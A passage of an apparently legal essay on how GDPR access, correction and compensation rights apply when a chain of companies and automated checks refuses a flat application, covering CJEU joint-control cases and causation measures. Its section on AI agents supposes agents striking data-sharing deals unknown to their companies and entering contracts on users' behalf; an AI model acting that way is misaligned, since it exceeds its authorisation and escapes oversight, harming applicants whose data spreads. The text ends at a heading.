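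Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for exercising legal rights. The chart of the whole model did worst because it contained nothing about the customer. Counterfactuals did somewhat better, and in a small majority of answers the experts rated them suitable for contesting a decision. But the experts did not think counterfactuals could show whether the decision was lawful and fair. One thought that a counterfactual "seems great to make a customer happy", since it shows how to improve creditworthiness, but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. Several wanted plain written text instead of charts. The experts judged the explanations much the same whether or not the refusal had been correct.

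Nine experts are too few to establish what the law requires, and State and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply generally. Only six of the nine assessed the counterfactuals, and four assessed the rules. Still, if specialists struggle with these explanations, a refused customer is unlikely to do better. The experts' task was also easier than many real cases because the study assumed that the bank explained its model voluntarily and truthfully, which CK could not assume about Dun & Bradstreet. The bank's model was the only one in the study, so the experts did not have to consider an explanation that cited another company's score without explaining how it was produced.

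### The names of the other companies

To reach the platform's suppliers, the applicant needs their names. Articles 13 and 14 let a company disclose either the recipients of someone's data or only "categories of recipient", so a privacy notice may mention credit agencies without naming one. Article 15(1)(c) uses the same phrase, and companies used to read it as giving them the same choice.

The CJEU's *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023) ended that. It is separate from the compensation case, which also involved the Austrian postal service. In January 2019, a man asked Österreichische Post who had received his data. The company told him that it offered data to trading partners for marketing, and referred him to a website. After he sued, it added that the recipients included mail-order advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties, but still named none. Two Austrian courts found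 this sufficient.

The CJEU held that the person making the request can choose between the recipients' names and their categories. If they ask for names, the company must provide them, because people cannot have their data corrected or erased by an organisation they cannot identify. The Court found support in Article 19, which requires a company to pass corrections on to recipients and to identify those recipients on request. A company may give categories alone only if it cannot identify the recipients, for example because it has not yet chosen them, or if it proves that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

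Article 15(1)(g) entitles people to "any available information" about the source of data that a company did not collect from them. This right is weaker than the right to learn who received the data, because a company that never recorded where an item came from has little to disclose. This should rarely be a problem with the platform, which had to send the applicant's details to each supplier to get a result. Each supplier is therefore a recipient as well as a source, and the platform must name it on request.

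### A request to every company in the chain

To reconstruct the refusal using these rights, the applicant would first send a request to the platform, the only company they know was involved. The reply should contain the results of the three checks and the names of the companies that supplied them. If software alone refused the application, the platform must also explain how it used these results. The applicant would then learn that the platform rejects everyone with a high fraud flag, however good their other results are.

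The applicant sends the second round of requests to the three suppliers. The company that checked the applicant's income should disclose the bank records it read and what it inferred from them, which may show that it overlooked a second salary. The credit agency should disclose the records it used, where it got them and which companies have received the score. It must also explain the score if the platform drew strongly on it, because the CJEU (2023) held in SCHUFA that such a score is itself a decision.

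The applicant's request to the fraud-screening company may fail because of the mistake the applicant is trying to find. Freiesleben and colleagues give records about a different person with the same name as a typical error, and note that people usually know only the data they entered themselves. If the company mixed up two people, its file may contain the other person's date of birth and address. A search for the date of birth on the applicant's proof of identity would then find no file. Under Article 12(2), a company may refuse certain requests if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

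The applicant can avoid this problem by quoting the reference number of the check, if the platform's reply included it. The company still cannot simply send the file, because it contains somebody else's data. But it could confirm that the date of birth in the file is not the applicant's, which would be enough to show the platform that the flag is wrong.

The applicant would send a third round of requests to the suppliers' own sources, such as a phone company that reported an unpaid bill or the database from which the screening company took its identity records. The list of recipients might also reveal an insurer that received the same fraud flag in February and turned the applicant down without mentioning the flag.

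By now the applicant has written to at least six companies. At one to three months a round, the requests could take three to nine months. If a company claims secrecy or doesn't answer, a complaint to the authority will add more time. A pending proposal would also give companies more grounds for refusing access requests.

### Links that stay hidden

Even if every company answers honestly, the replies may omit parts of the chain. The duty to explain the logic is certain only for decisions that Article 22 covers. If an employee at the platform really considered the application, the applicant can still obtain the three results and their sources, but on the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's reading the platform does not have to explain how its software weighed them. The Austrian authority's broader reading would help the applicant, because the words "at least in those cases" allow for an explanation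 in other cases.

The screening company must explain the flag if the platform relied heavily on it. To show that it did, the applicant needs to know how the platform used the flag, but the platform may not have to explain this if an employee made the decision. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice's presumption about refusals that closely follow a score would help the applicant. Elsewhere, the applicant may have to persuade the screening company with little more than the flag and the date of the refusal.

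Other systems affect the result without holding any data about the applicant. Suppose a data company sells the platform a table of average rent arrears by postcode, and the software deducts points for the applicant's postcode. The data company never received the applicant's name, so it can truthfully reply that it has no data about them. The platform need not name the company in its own reply, because the company is neither a source nor a recipient of the applicant's data. The platform's explanation should still mention the deduction, because the CJEU interpreted the "logic involved" to include the use of "personal data and other data". But the applicant would have no right of access to the figures behind the table, and could not check whether it was out of date.

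A supplier may also have deleted its data. For example, the screening company might check an identity, send the platform a flag and erase its working records within an hour. Keeping little data is usually good practice under the GDPR, but here it would leave the applicant with a flag that nobody can trace.

An applicant can learn the rule that combines the outputs only if one company has such a rule and must explain it. The platform meets both conditions if its software made the refusal, but it can explain only how it combines finished results. In the earlier example of the new job, the platform could explain the points for income and the agency could explain the lower credit score, but neither would have to tell the applicant that the two changes would cancel out.

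Some outcomes have no combining rule. In the earlier example of the mistakenly frozen bank account, each company can explain its own step, but none has to describe the whole sequence, and probably none knows it. The tenant would have to work it out by comparing the dates in the replies from the bank, the landlord, the credit agency and the letting platform.

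## Which organisation must answer: controllers, joint controllers and suppliers

The applicant now has the names of the companies behind the refusal and perhaps some record of the fraud flag. Each company's duties to the applicant depend on its role under the GDPR. The rights to see and correct data, obtain human intervention and contest a decision apply against a controller. A processor must help its controller respond, but the applicant cannot demand a review from the processor. A company that only sold the platform software, and neither handled personal data nor decided how to use it, generally has no duties to the applicant under the GDPR, though product liability law may cover it.

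### How the law assigns the roles

An organisation's role depends on whether it determines the purposes and means of the processing. A supplier that decides for itself what to do with the data is not a processor, even if its contract calls it one. Two organisations that decide together why and how to process the data are joint controllers, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, explains.

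A processor may not subcontract without the controller's consent, and it remains liable to the controller if the subcontractor fails to protect the data. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing.

One company can therefore have two roles. The company that checks the flat applicant's income may be the platform's processor when it reads the bank statements, and a controller when it keeps them to improve a product it sells to others. The applicant would have to send a request about the check to the platform, and a request about the product to the income-check company.

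### The joint-control cases

The CJEU has interpreted joint control broadly. Its three leading judgments of 2018 and 2019 concerned the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept nearly the same definition of a controller.

The CJEU's *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018) (*Wirtschaftsakademie*) concerned an education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices that stayed active for two years, and gave the company anonymous statistics about its visitors. Neither Facebook nor the company told visitors about this. In November 2011, the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page. The company objected that it was not responsible for what Facebook did.

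The Court held that the company was a joint controller because it had created a page that allowed Facebook to place cookies even on the devices of people without a Facebook account. The company could also use filters to choose what the statistics covered and whose data Facebook used for them. Merely using a social network would not have made it jointly responsible for the network's processing. It did not matter that the company never saw the personal data. The Court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, because they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

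Five weeks later, the Court went further in *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018). Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes about the people they visited, including their religious beliefs and family circumstances, without those people's knowledge. The religious community said it did not require the notes or know what was in them. But it organised and encouraged the preaching, allocated areas to its members, and knew in general terms that they collected data to spread its faith. The Court held that this was enough to make the community a joint controller with its members, even if it had no access to the notes and had given no written instructions about them.

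In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU limited a website operator's joint controllership to part of the processing. Fashion ID, an online clothing shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When anyone opened the site, the button made their browser send personal data to Facebook, even if they didn't click on it or have a Facebook account. Without the button, there would have been no transfer. Both companies had an economic interest in the transfer, because the shop hoped for more publicity and Facebook could use the data commercially. The Court concluded that the shop was a joint controller only for collecting the data and transmitting them to Facebook.

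The Court held that an organisation is a joint controller only for operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine. It is not a controller for "operations that precede or are subsequent in the overall chain of processing" if it determines neither their purposes nor their means, although national law may still make it liable on some other basis. The shop therefore had to inform visitors about the collection and transfer of their data, and obtain their consent to both where the law required it, but it had no such duties for anything Facebook did with the data afterwards.

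The limit is reasonable because, as the German court that referred the case pointed out, a website operator does not know the scope or purpose of Facebook's processing. A duty to inform visitors about all of it would in practice ban embedding the button. But *Fashion ID* also divides a chain into stages, and *When a 'Like' is not a 'Like'*, an academic critique of the judgment, expresses doubt that this achieves the Court's aim of leaving no gaps in people's protection. If the whole chain harms someone, each company may be responsible only for its own stage.

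The CJEU kept the limit under the GDPR in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024). IAB Europe, an association of advertising businesses, wrote the rules that its members used to record whether internet users had consented to advertising. The record was a string of characters that websites, data brokers and advertising platforms passed to one another. According to ICLR's law report *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the association argued that it could not access the data and was not a controller. The Court held that an association can be a joint controller if it influences the processing through binding rules for its own purposes. It is also responsible for what members and others later do on the basis of the recorded preferences, such as showing personalised advertising, only if it influenced the purposes and means of that later processing.

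### Successive controllers

Organisations can also process the same data one after another without being joint controllers. In the CJEU's *État belge v Autorité de protection des données* (2024), usually called Belgian State, a notary prepared a company document for Belgium's official journal and mistakenly included a passage with the names of two shareholders, the sums the company had paid them and their bank account numbers. One shareholder asked the public service in charge of the journal to delete the passage, but it refused. National law required the service to publish such documents as it received them.

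The Court held that the body in charge of the journal could still be a controller, since national law had determined the purposes and means of its processing. That body was solely responsible for complying with the GDPR's principles in the processing the law required of it, unless national law made it jointly responsible with others. An earlier mistake by someone else did not change this.

The ruling helps the flat applicant. If the platform receives a false fraud flag and stores it, the platform is responsible for its own use of the flag and cannot simply refer the applicant to the screening company. The comparison is not exact, because Belgian law had assigned the journal its task, whereas the platform chose to buy the flag. But that choice is a reason to hold the platform more responsible. The ruling also means that the platform is not responsible for the screening company's earlier processing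 just because the platform came next in the chain.

### The roles in the refused flat

The platform is the easiest organisation to classify. It is a controller for the refusal because it decides to screen applicants, chooses the suppliers and sets the rule that combines their results.

The landlord's role depends on what the platform lets landlords decide. If the landlord can set a minimum credit score or exclude anybody with a fraud flag, these settings resemble the filters on the fan page, and the landlord is probably a joint controller for the selection. A landlord who only advertises the flat and receives ten names has much less influence over the software, but still decides what to do with those ten people's data. If a large housing company runs the whole selection and the platform only follows its instructions, the housing company is the controller and the platform is its processor.

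The credit agency keeps its own records and sells scores to many customers, so it is normally a separate controller. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU applied Article 22 to a credit agency by interpreting the word "decision", and did not need to find that the agency and the bank were joint controllers. One could argue from *Fashion ID* that the platform and the agency jointly control the exchange of data between them, particularly if the agency adds each enquiry to its own file. That would make both answerable to the applicant for the exchange, but would not make the platform responsible for calculating the score or the agency responsible for the refusal.

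Joint control over the calculation is more plausible if the platform commissions a special tenant score and tells the agency which factors to include. The CJEU (2023) considered a comparable case about a Lithuanian health app that a public health body had wanted. *The EU Court of Justice clarifies key provisions of the GDPR*, a note by the law firm De Bandt, reports that the body had helped to determine the app's parameters, such as the questions it asked users. The court held that the body could be a controller even though it had processed no data itself and had never acquired the app. A platform that designs the agency's tenant score has at least as much influence over the score as the health body had over the app.

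The fraud-screening company is a separate controller if it maintains its own database and decides whom to flag. It could instead be a processor if it only compares the applicant's documents with records the platform has chosen and uses the data for nothing else.

On the most likely facts, the applicant's position is as follows.

| Company | Likely role | What the applicant may demand from it |
|---|---|---|
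| Letting platform | Controller for the refusal | A copy and correction of the data it holds, an explanation, human intervention and contestation |
| Landlord who sets the criteria | Joint controller for the selection | The same rights concerning the selection |
| Credit agency | Separate controller for its records and score | A copy and correction of its data, and Article 22 rights if the platform drew strongly on the score |
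| Fraud-screening company with its own database | Separate controller for its records and flag | A copy and correction of its data, and Article 22 rights if the platform drew strongly on the flag |
| Income-check company following instructions | Processor | Nothing directly; the platform must answer for the check |

The last row may be the best result for the applicant, though it looks like the worst. The platform has to answer for its processor's work, can order the processor to hand over the bank records, and cannot claim that the income check is another company's decision. If all three suppliers were processors, the applicant could contest the whole chain with one letter. But suppliers that build databases for many customers can't become processors just by signing a contract, since they would still be using the data for their own purposes.

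The GDPR has three rules that let a person reach organisations other than the company they first contacted.

### Exercising rights against any joint controller

Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree who will perform which duties, and to make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. Even if the controllers agree that the platform will handle all requests, Article 26(3) allows the applicant to exercise their rights against each of them.

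If the landlord is a joint controller for the selection, the applicant can therefore demand human intervention from the landlord, who may be more willing than the platform to reconsider and still has the flat to let. The landlord can't refuse on the ground that the platform's terms assign complaints to the platform.

The companies may deny being joint controllers and may have no agreement to show. Under the CJEU's ruling on the Lithuanian app, the lack of a formal arrangement does not defeat a claim of joint control. But the applicant has to prove what each company influenced, and the evidence will mostly be in the platform's settings and its contract with the landlord.

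Article 26(3) also applies only to processing that the controllers jointly control. A landlord who is jointly responsible for the selection does not become responsible for the credit agency's records. Within that limit, a person can exercise their rights against every joint controller, but only some of them may be able to do what the person asks. Wirtschaftsakademie, for example, was jointly responsible for data it had never seen, so a person who asked such a company for a copy would depend on its ability to obtain the data from Facebook.

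### Passing on a correction

Article 19 also applies to separate controllers. A controller that corrects, erases or restricts the use of someone's data must tell every recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort.

Suppose the fraud-screening company admits on 10 May that it confused the applicant with somebody else, and removes the flag. It had sent the flag to the platform, an insurer and a phone company, so it must now inform all three, including the phone company, which the applicant had not thought to ask. After one successful request, the applicant does not have to notify each company separately.

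But Article 19 does not require the platform to reopen its refusal or the insurer to reconsider the application it rejected in February. Both could update their files and do nothing else. The applicant would have to contest each decision separately, if Article 22 covers it, and could use the notice as evidence.

The duty to pass on corrections also runs only from the company that disclosed the data to the companies that received them. If the applicant persuades the platform to correct its copy of the flag, Article 19 does not oblige the platform to tell the screening company, because the screening company was the source of the flag and not a recipient. The screening company could then send the same flag to another platform. Applicants should therefore ask for a correction as close to the original source as they can, even though the company that refused them is usually a recipient.

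If a phone company corrects an unpaid bill that it had reported to a credit agency, it must tell the agency. It doesn't have to tell the platform, because it never sent the platform anything, so whether the platform learns of the correction depends on the agency. The regulators' 2017 guidelines apply the right to correction to a score as well as to the data behind it, so the agency should recalculate a score that relied on the false bill and tell the companies that received the old one. The guidelines are more convincing than the objection an agency might raise, that the old score accurately recorded its estimate at the time, because a lender or landlord uses the score as information about the person and not as a historical record. But the correction still has to pass through two companies, and Article 19 sets no deadline for either.

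### Liability for the whole damage

Under Article 82(4), if several controllers or processors are involved in "the same processing" and are responsible for the damage it caused, each is liable to pay compensation for the entire damage. Article 82(5) then lets a controller or processor that has paid in full recover from the others the part that corresponds to their responsibility.

Suppose the applicant spends 1,200 euros on temporary accommodation and a court awards another 600 euros for distress. If the platform and the screening company are both responsible, the applicant can claim all 1,800 euros from the platform. The platform might then recover 1,500 euros from the screening company, and any dispute about that share is between the two companies. The applicant doesn't have to work out how much each company contributed to the harm, or bear the loss if the screening company goes bankrupt.

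The rule applies to a company only if it is responsible under the earlier paragraphs of Article 82. Those paragraphs require an infringement of the GDPR, and a controller escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If the platform had no reason to doubt the flag, had a valid exception under Article 22(2) and reviewed the refusal properly, it may not have infringed the GDPR.

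The meaning of "the same processing" is less clear. Following *Fashion ID*, a company could argue that calculating a flag, sending it and refusing an applicant are separate operations under different controllers, so that nobody is liable for the whole. The wording of Article 82(4) supports a broader interpretation, because it refers to companies "involved" in the same processing and does not require them to be joint controllers. The GDPR also defines processing as an operation or a set of operations, so a court could treat the platform's enquiry, the supplier's reply and the refusal as one set. This would fit the rule's stated aim of effective compensation, at least where the whole exchange takes seconds and concerns a single application.

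The broader interpretation becomes harder to defend as the chain gets longer. In the earlier example of the mistakenly frozen bank account, the bank, the landlord, the credit agency and the next letting platform acted months apart and for different reasons. Treating their actions as one processing operation would make each company liable for damage the others caused. If they are separate operations, the tenant would probably need a separate claim against each company that broke the law, and would have to link each infringement to a particular part of the damage. The tenant may be unable to prove that link if another company's output would have led to the same refusal.

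### Algorithmic supply chains

Researchers outside data protection law have studied the same difficulty as a supply chain problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) credits Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) with an early account of how responsibility for AI systems spreads across the organisations that develop, deploy and operate them. They describe outcomes as produced jointly by several actors connected by flows of data, so an inquiry into a single developer or user can miss much of what happened. The letting platform's own software, for example, may be only ten lines long, while other companies' systems carry out most of the steps.

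This account fits interacting systems better than the GDPR's roles do, because it traces the connections between organisations back from the outcome, whereas the GDPR looks for whoever controls a processing operation. But an applicant could not use it to work out whom to sue. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations supply which others, so a regulator trying to trace a supply chain would have little research to work from.

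*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why it may be a mistake to make the organisation at the end of a chain answer for everything. Suppliers often don't share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and may not know that they have created one. Other risks arise when several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when somebody uses the finished system. The paper calls this "accountability fragmentation" and proposes allocating responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the regulated user's responsibility.

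The CJEU already does something similar when it assesses how responsible each joint controller is, but only among organisations that jointly determine the processing. If the credit agency's way of scoring a new job and the platform's points system are each reasonable and only their combination is unfair, neither company controls the other's part, so dividing responsibility by contribution would require a duty that covers both. Joint control does not provide one.

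### AI agents

So far, somebody at the platform has chosen its suppliers, but an AI agent may choose them itself. The Spanish regulator, AEPD, describes an agent in its guide *Agentic artificial intelligence* (2026) as a system that uses language models to meet a goal, breaks the task into steps and calls on internal and external services to carry them out. An AI letting agent told to find a reliable tenant by Friday might work out for itself which checks to run.

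Regulators agree that the agent is not the controller. The UK has its own version of the GDPR with similar roles, and its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is expressly not guidance. The report's chapter on risks, *Data protection and privacy risks* (2026), rejects the idea that agents are legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. However, the ICO lists the allocation of controller and processor roles in the agentic supply chain among the new risks.

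The AEPD suggests a way to allocate them, which is to imagine that people performed the same task. If an organisation's agent books an employee's trip, the legal analysis should be the same as if an office assistant or an outside travel agency had booked it. The guide then works through the outside services that an agent may contact:

- A service that supplies only non-personal information, such as opening hours, and cannot link the request to a user has no role under data protection law.
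- A service that receives personal data to carry out part of the organisation's task, such as translating a document, is a processor.
- A company that supplies the agent itself as a service is also a processor to the extent that it handles personal data for the organisation's task.
- An organisation that exchanges personal data with the agent for its own purposes is a separate controller, as when a clinic's agent sends treatment data to a patient's insurer.

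When one organisation's agent interacts with another's, each organisation is therefore normally the controller for what its own agent does, and the exchange is a disclosure from one controller to another. If the platform's agent sends an identity check request to the screening company's agent, the roles are the same as if two ordinary computer systems had exchanged the request. However, an organisation that works on the other's behalf is a processor, whether or not it uses an agent.

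Agents may exchange data without anyone having planned it. Suppose the platform's agent finds a data broker that no employee has heard of, and the broker's agent supplies a report of old debts. The platform is still the controller for obtaining and using the report, because it deployed an agent that was free to look for one. But the AEPD expects controllers to design and document their data flows and to identify each outside organisation and its role. The platform can do this in advance only if it limits the agent to approved services. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that a provider deploying an agent for a business client must document whether it is a controller, a processor or a joint controller, and that this is a legal rather than a technical question.

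A list of approved services would also help with contracts. Article 28 requires a binding contract between a controller and its processor. If an agent engages a new service halfway through a task, there may be no such contract, or the agent may accept whatever terms the service offers. The AEPD warns that agents could give consent, enter into contracts or create new relationships with controllers on a user's behalf.

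The CJEU's cases do not settle whether two agents can make their organisations joint controllers. Suppose the agents agree that the broker will also report on the applicant's relatives, in return for the platform's data about former tenants. Both companies benefit and both agents shaped the exchange, as in *Fashion ID*. But neither company knows about the agreement, whereas the clothing shop in that case was fully aware of what the "Like" button did, and the Jehovah's Witnesses community knew in general terms about its members' notes. A court could still find joint control by treating each agent as its company's instrument, although none of those five judgments does so. It probably should, since otherwise a company would gain by not supervising its agent.

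It may also matter whether the platform runs the agent itself or buys it as a service. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU held that a regulator can fine a controller for its processor's conduct unless the processor acted for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have consented to. A platform might use this defence if a supplier's agent sent an applicant's health data to three insurers. The defence would be weak if the platform's instructions were broad enough to allow almost anything. It is not available to a platform that runs the agent on its own computers, because no processor is involved.

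The applicant may also have an agent, such as an assistant that applies for forty flats on their behalf. The applicant is not the controller of their own application in any useful sense, and the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but it does not exempt the company that provides the assistant. If the assistant misreads a payslip and enters 1,400 euros instead of 2,400, the platform must correct its record once the applicant shows the mistake. The applicant would need to ask the assistant's provider why it happened and whether the same figure went to the other thirty-nine landlords.

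Treating an agent as its controller's instrument gives people somebody to hold responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the simplest part of the analysis and the least adequate, because it establishes who is liable for the processing but not whether the agent's action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. Reversibility matters most to someone refused a flat, since somebody else may have moved in by the time the platform accepts full responsibility.

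The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. A present-day system may use sources the company has approved, but a future agent could draw on a vast number of data sets and make further inferences from them, making the original error and its effects hard to find and correct. The AEPD adds that an agent may take a different path each time it performs the same task, so repeating the application may not reveal what happened the first time. Unless the platform logged every service its agent contacted, it might be unable to name the other organisations involved, even if it is the right one to answer the applicant.

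## Why a successful challenge to one controller can leave the outcome unchanged

Even if the applicant finds every company in the chain and they all answer honestly, the applicant can prove several mistakes and still not get the refusal reversed.

A simplified version of the platform's software shows how this can happen. Each bad result on the three checks adds 4 risk points, and the software refuses anyone with 8 points or more. The applicant has a poor credit score, a fraud flag and insufficient income, which makes 12 points.

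All three results are wrong. The credit agency listed a paid phone bill as unpaid, the fraud-screening company confused the applicant with someone of the same name, and the income-check company overlooked a second salary. With accurate data, the applicant would have had no risk points.

### Three reviews of the same refusal

The applicant sends the platform a passport to show that the fraud flag belongs to somebody else. A reviewer agrees, removes the flag's 4 points, leaves the other two results as they are and gets a total of 8, so the refusal stands. Two colleagues deal with the applicant's separate complaints about the phone bill and the missing salary. All three work from the file as it was on the day of the refusal.

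| What the reviewer corrects | Credit score | Fraud flag | Income check | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Refused |
| Fraud flag | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Refused |
| Credit score | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | Refused |
| Income check | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | Refused |
| Fraud flag and credit score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Accepted |

Each reviewer has found a real mistake and done the calculation correctly, but has still confirmed a refusal that would not have occurred if the data had been accurate.

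The outcome stays the same only because each reviewer corrects one input and leaves the others unchanged. If the platform had saved the first correction before the second review began, the second reviewer would have calculated 4 points and accepted the applicant. A reviewer may start from the original file because Article 22(3) gives a right to contest "the decision", which the platform made with the data it held that day, or because the complaints arrive in the same week and go to different employees. If the applicant complains to the three suppliers instead, each can check only its own output.

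A reviewer is sometimes right to confirm the refusal. If the fraud flag were the only mistake, the correct total would be 8, and the platform refuses everyone with 8 points. If the credit score is also wrong, the correct total is at most 4 and the platform should accept the applicant. A reviewer who checks only the flag gets 8 in both cases and cannot tell them apart. Freiesleben and colleagues would reverse a refusal if the software accepts the person once the wrong data are corrected, but a reviewer who applies this test to one item at a time will still confirm the refusal when both items are wrong.

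A counterfactual explanation may even discourage the applicant. For each of these three mistakes, the platform could truthfully say that it would have refused the application even without that mistake. After hearing this about the flag, the applicant may see little point in disputing a phone bill.

### But-for causes and overdetermination

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm).

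None of the three mistakes is a but-for cause of the refusal, because the total would still be 8 without that mistake. This is overdetermination, where enough causes are present that removing any one leaves the outcome unchanged. A standard example is two fires that merge and destroy a house, when either would have destroyed it alone. Each person who started a fire could argue that the house would have burned down anyway. If a court accepted both arguments, it would have to conclude that neither fire burned down the house.

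Anglo-American courts reject that conclusion and hold both people liable. They also impose liability when there are three or more factors and any two are enough to cause the harm, and the refusal of the flat has this structure. Some legal theorists have replaced the but-for test with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, the fraud flag is a cause if it belongs to a group of factors that is enough for a refusal but would not be enough without the flag. The flag and the income check together make 8 points, which is enough, and the income check alone makes 4, which is not, so the flag is a cause. By the same reasoning, the other two results are also causes.

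The GDPR does not specify how a court should treat harm that any one of several causes would have produced on its own. Article 82 provides compensation for damage suffered "as a result of" an infringement, and a supplier could argue that the applicant would have lost the flat anyway. A court that followed the reasoning about the two fires would reject this defence.

The screening company might do better by describing its mistake as an omission, saying that it merely failed to compare two dates of birth. Anglo-American courts mostly do not impose liability for an omission if somebody else's omission would have been enough to cause the same harm. The applicant could reply that the company acted by sending the platform a false warning, which seems the better description. But even if the claim succeeded, the applicant would receive money rather than a new decision about the flat.

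### When one result feeds another

Now suppose the credit agency also buys fraud flags. Of the credit score's 4 points, 2 come from the flag and 2 from the phone bill. The platform still receives three bad results worth 4 points each.

| Stage | Credit score | Fraud flag | Income check | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refusal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | Refused |
| The platform removes the flag | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Refused |
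| The agency also removes the flag's effect on its score | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | Accepted |

Here the mistaken identity is a but-for cause of the refusal. Without it, the total would have been 6, even if the phone bill and the missing salary had not been corrected. But a reviewer at the platform who removes the flag and leaves the credit score at 4 will conclude that the flag made no difference.

The reviewer's conclusion depends on what the credit score would have been if the screening company had never raised the flag. The but-for test is generally weak on such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who destroys a ship's life preserver before a sailor drowns for lack of one. To decide whether the sailor would otherwise have survived, a court has to imagine what would have happened to the life preserver, which heavy seas might have destroyed anyway. In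 the case of the flat there is a definite answer, but it is in the credit agency's system, and the platform may not know that the agency uses fraud flags.

Article 19 requires the screening company to tell the agency about the correction, but the agency may still update its score too late to help the applicant. Suppose the platform reviews the refusal on 12 May and the agency updates its score on 20 May. Even if the reviewer requests a fresh credit score on 12 May, that score still adds 4 points, for a total of 8. A new application on 21 May would succeed with 6 points, but by then the platform may have let the flat to someone else.

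### Measuring responsibility

The but-for test shows only whether a factor changed the outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a measure of how close it came to doing so. Their main example is an election won 11–0. No single vote is a but-for cause, because the candidate would still have won 10–1 if one voter had switched sides. But if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive.

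Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other votes must change before the result depends on any one voter, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

In the original version of the flat example, N is 1. If the income check had been good, the total would have been 8, and removing the flag would then have reduced it to 4. The flag's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. The other two results also have a degree of 1/2. The three degrees add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of the refusal.

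The Shapley value does divide the outcome into shares. Economists originally used it to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together. As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, it is the average of what each participant adds. To calculate it for the flat, one adds the three bad results in every possible order and notes which one brings the total to 8:

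- credit score, fraud flag, income check: the fraud flag
- credit score, income check, fraud flag: the income check
- fraud flag, credit score, income check: the credit score
- fraud flag, income check, credit score: the income check
- income check, credit score, fraud flag: the credit score
- income check, fraud flag, credit score: the fraud flag

Each result changes the outcome in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a participant that contributes nothing gets a value of zero. If the platform had also run an employment check and the applicant had passed it, that check's value would be zero.

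The numbers change if the fraud flag feeds the credit score. The mistaken identity then accounts for 6 points, the phone bill for 2 and the missing salary for 4. The mistaken identity brings the total to 8 or more in four of the six orders, and the phone bill and the missing salary do so in one order each.

| Mistake | Separate results: degree | Separate results: Shapley value | Flag feeds the score: degree | Flag feeds the score: Shapley value |
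|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Phone bill | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Missing salary | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The platform's file contains the same three 4s in both versions. Someone with only that file would give each supplier an equal share, even if the screening company's mistake had caused half of the credit agency's points.

The degree and the Shapley value both measure how much a factor contributed to the outcome, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. If the applicant's income had in fact been too low, the income check would still have a degree of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/3. Neither measure is a legal test, and no provision of the GDPR uses them. A court would first ask which companies had broken a duty.

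Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure leaves out intentions and the other actions someone could have taken, both of which seem necessary for moral judgments. They separately define a degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a person should expect given what they know. Suppose the screening company knows that 20% of its customers refuse everyone it flags, 50% are in the same position as the platform, with two other bad results, and 30% ignore the flag. Its degree of blame for sending a false flag is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.45. This measure is closer to how people judge carelessness. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

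The Shapley value has other drawbacks as a measure of fault. According to *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), a value based on it measures each participant's responsibility relative to the others in one model and is not intended for comparisons between models. If a fourth supplier had also added 4 points, each supplier's value would have fallen from 1/3 to 1/4, although the original three had done nothing differently. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions the objection that participants who contribute more to a task may get more of the blame. At the letting platform, an accurate check that added many points could get a larger share of the blame than a false one that added few.

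### The problem of many hands

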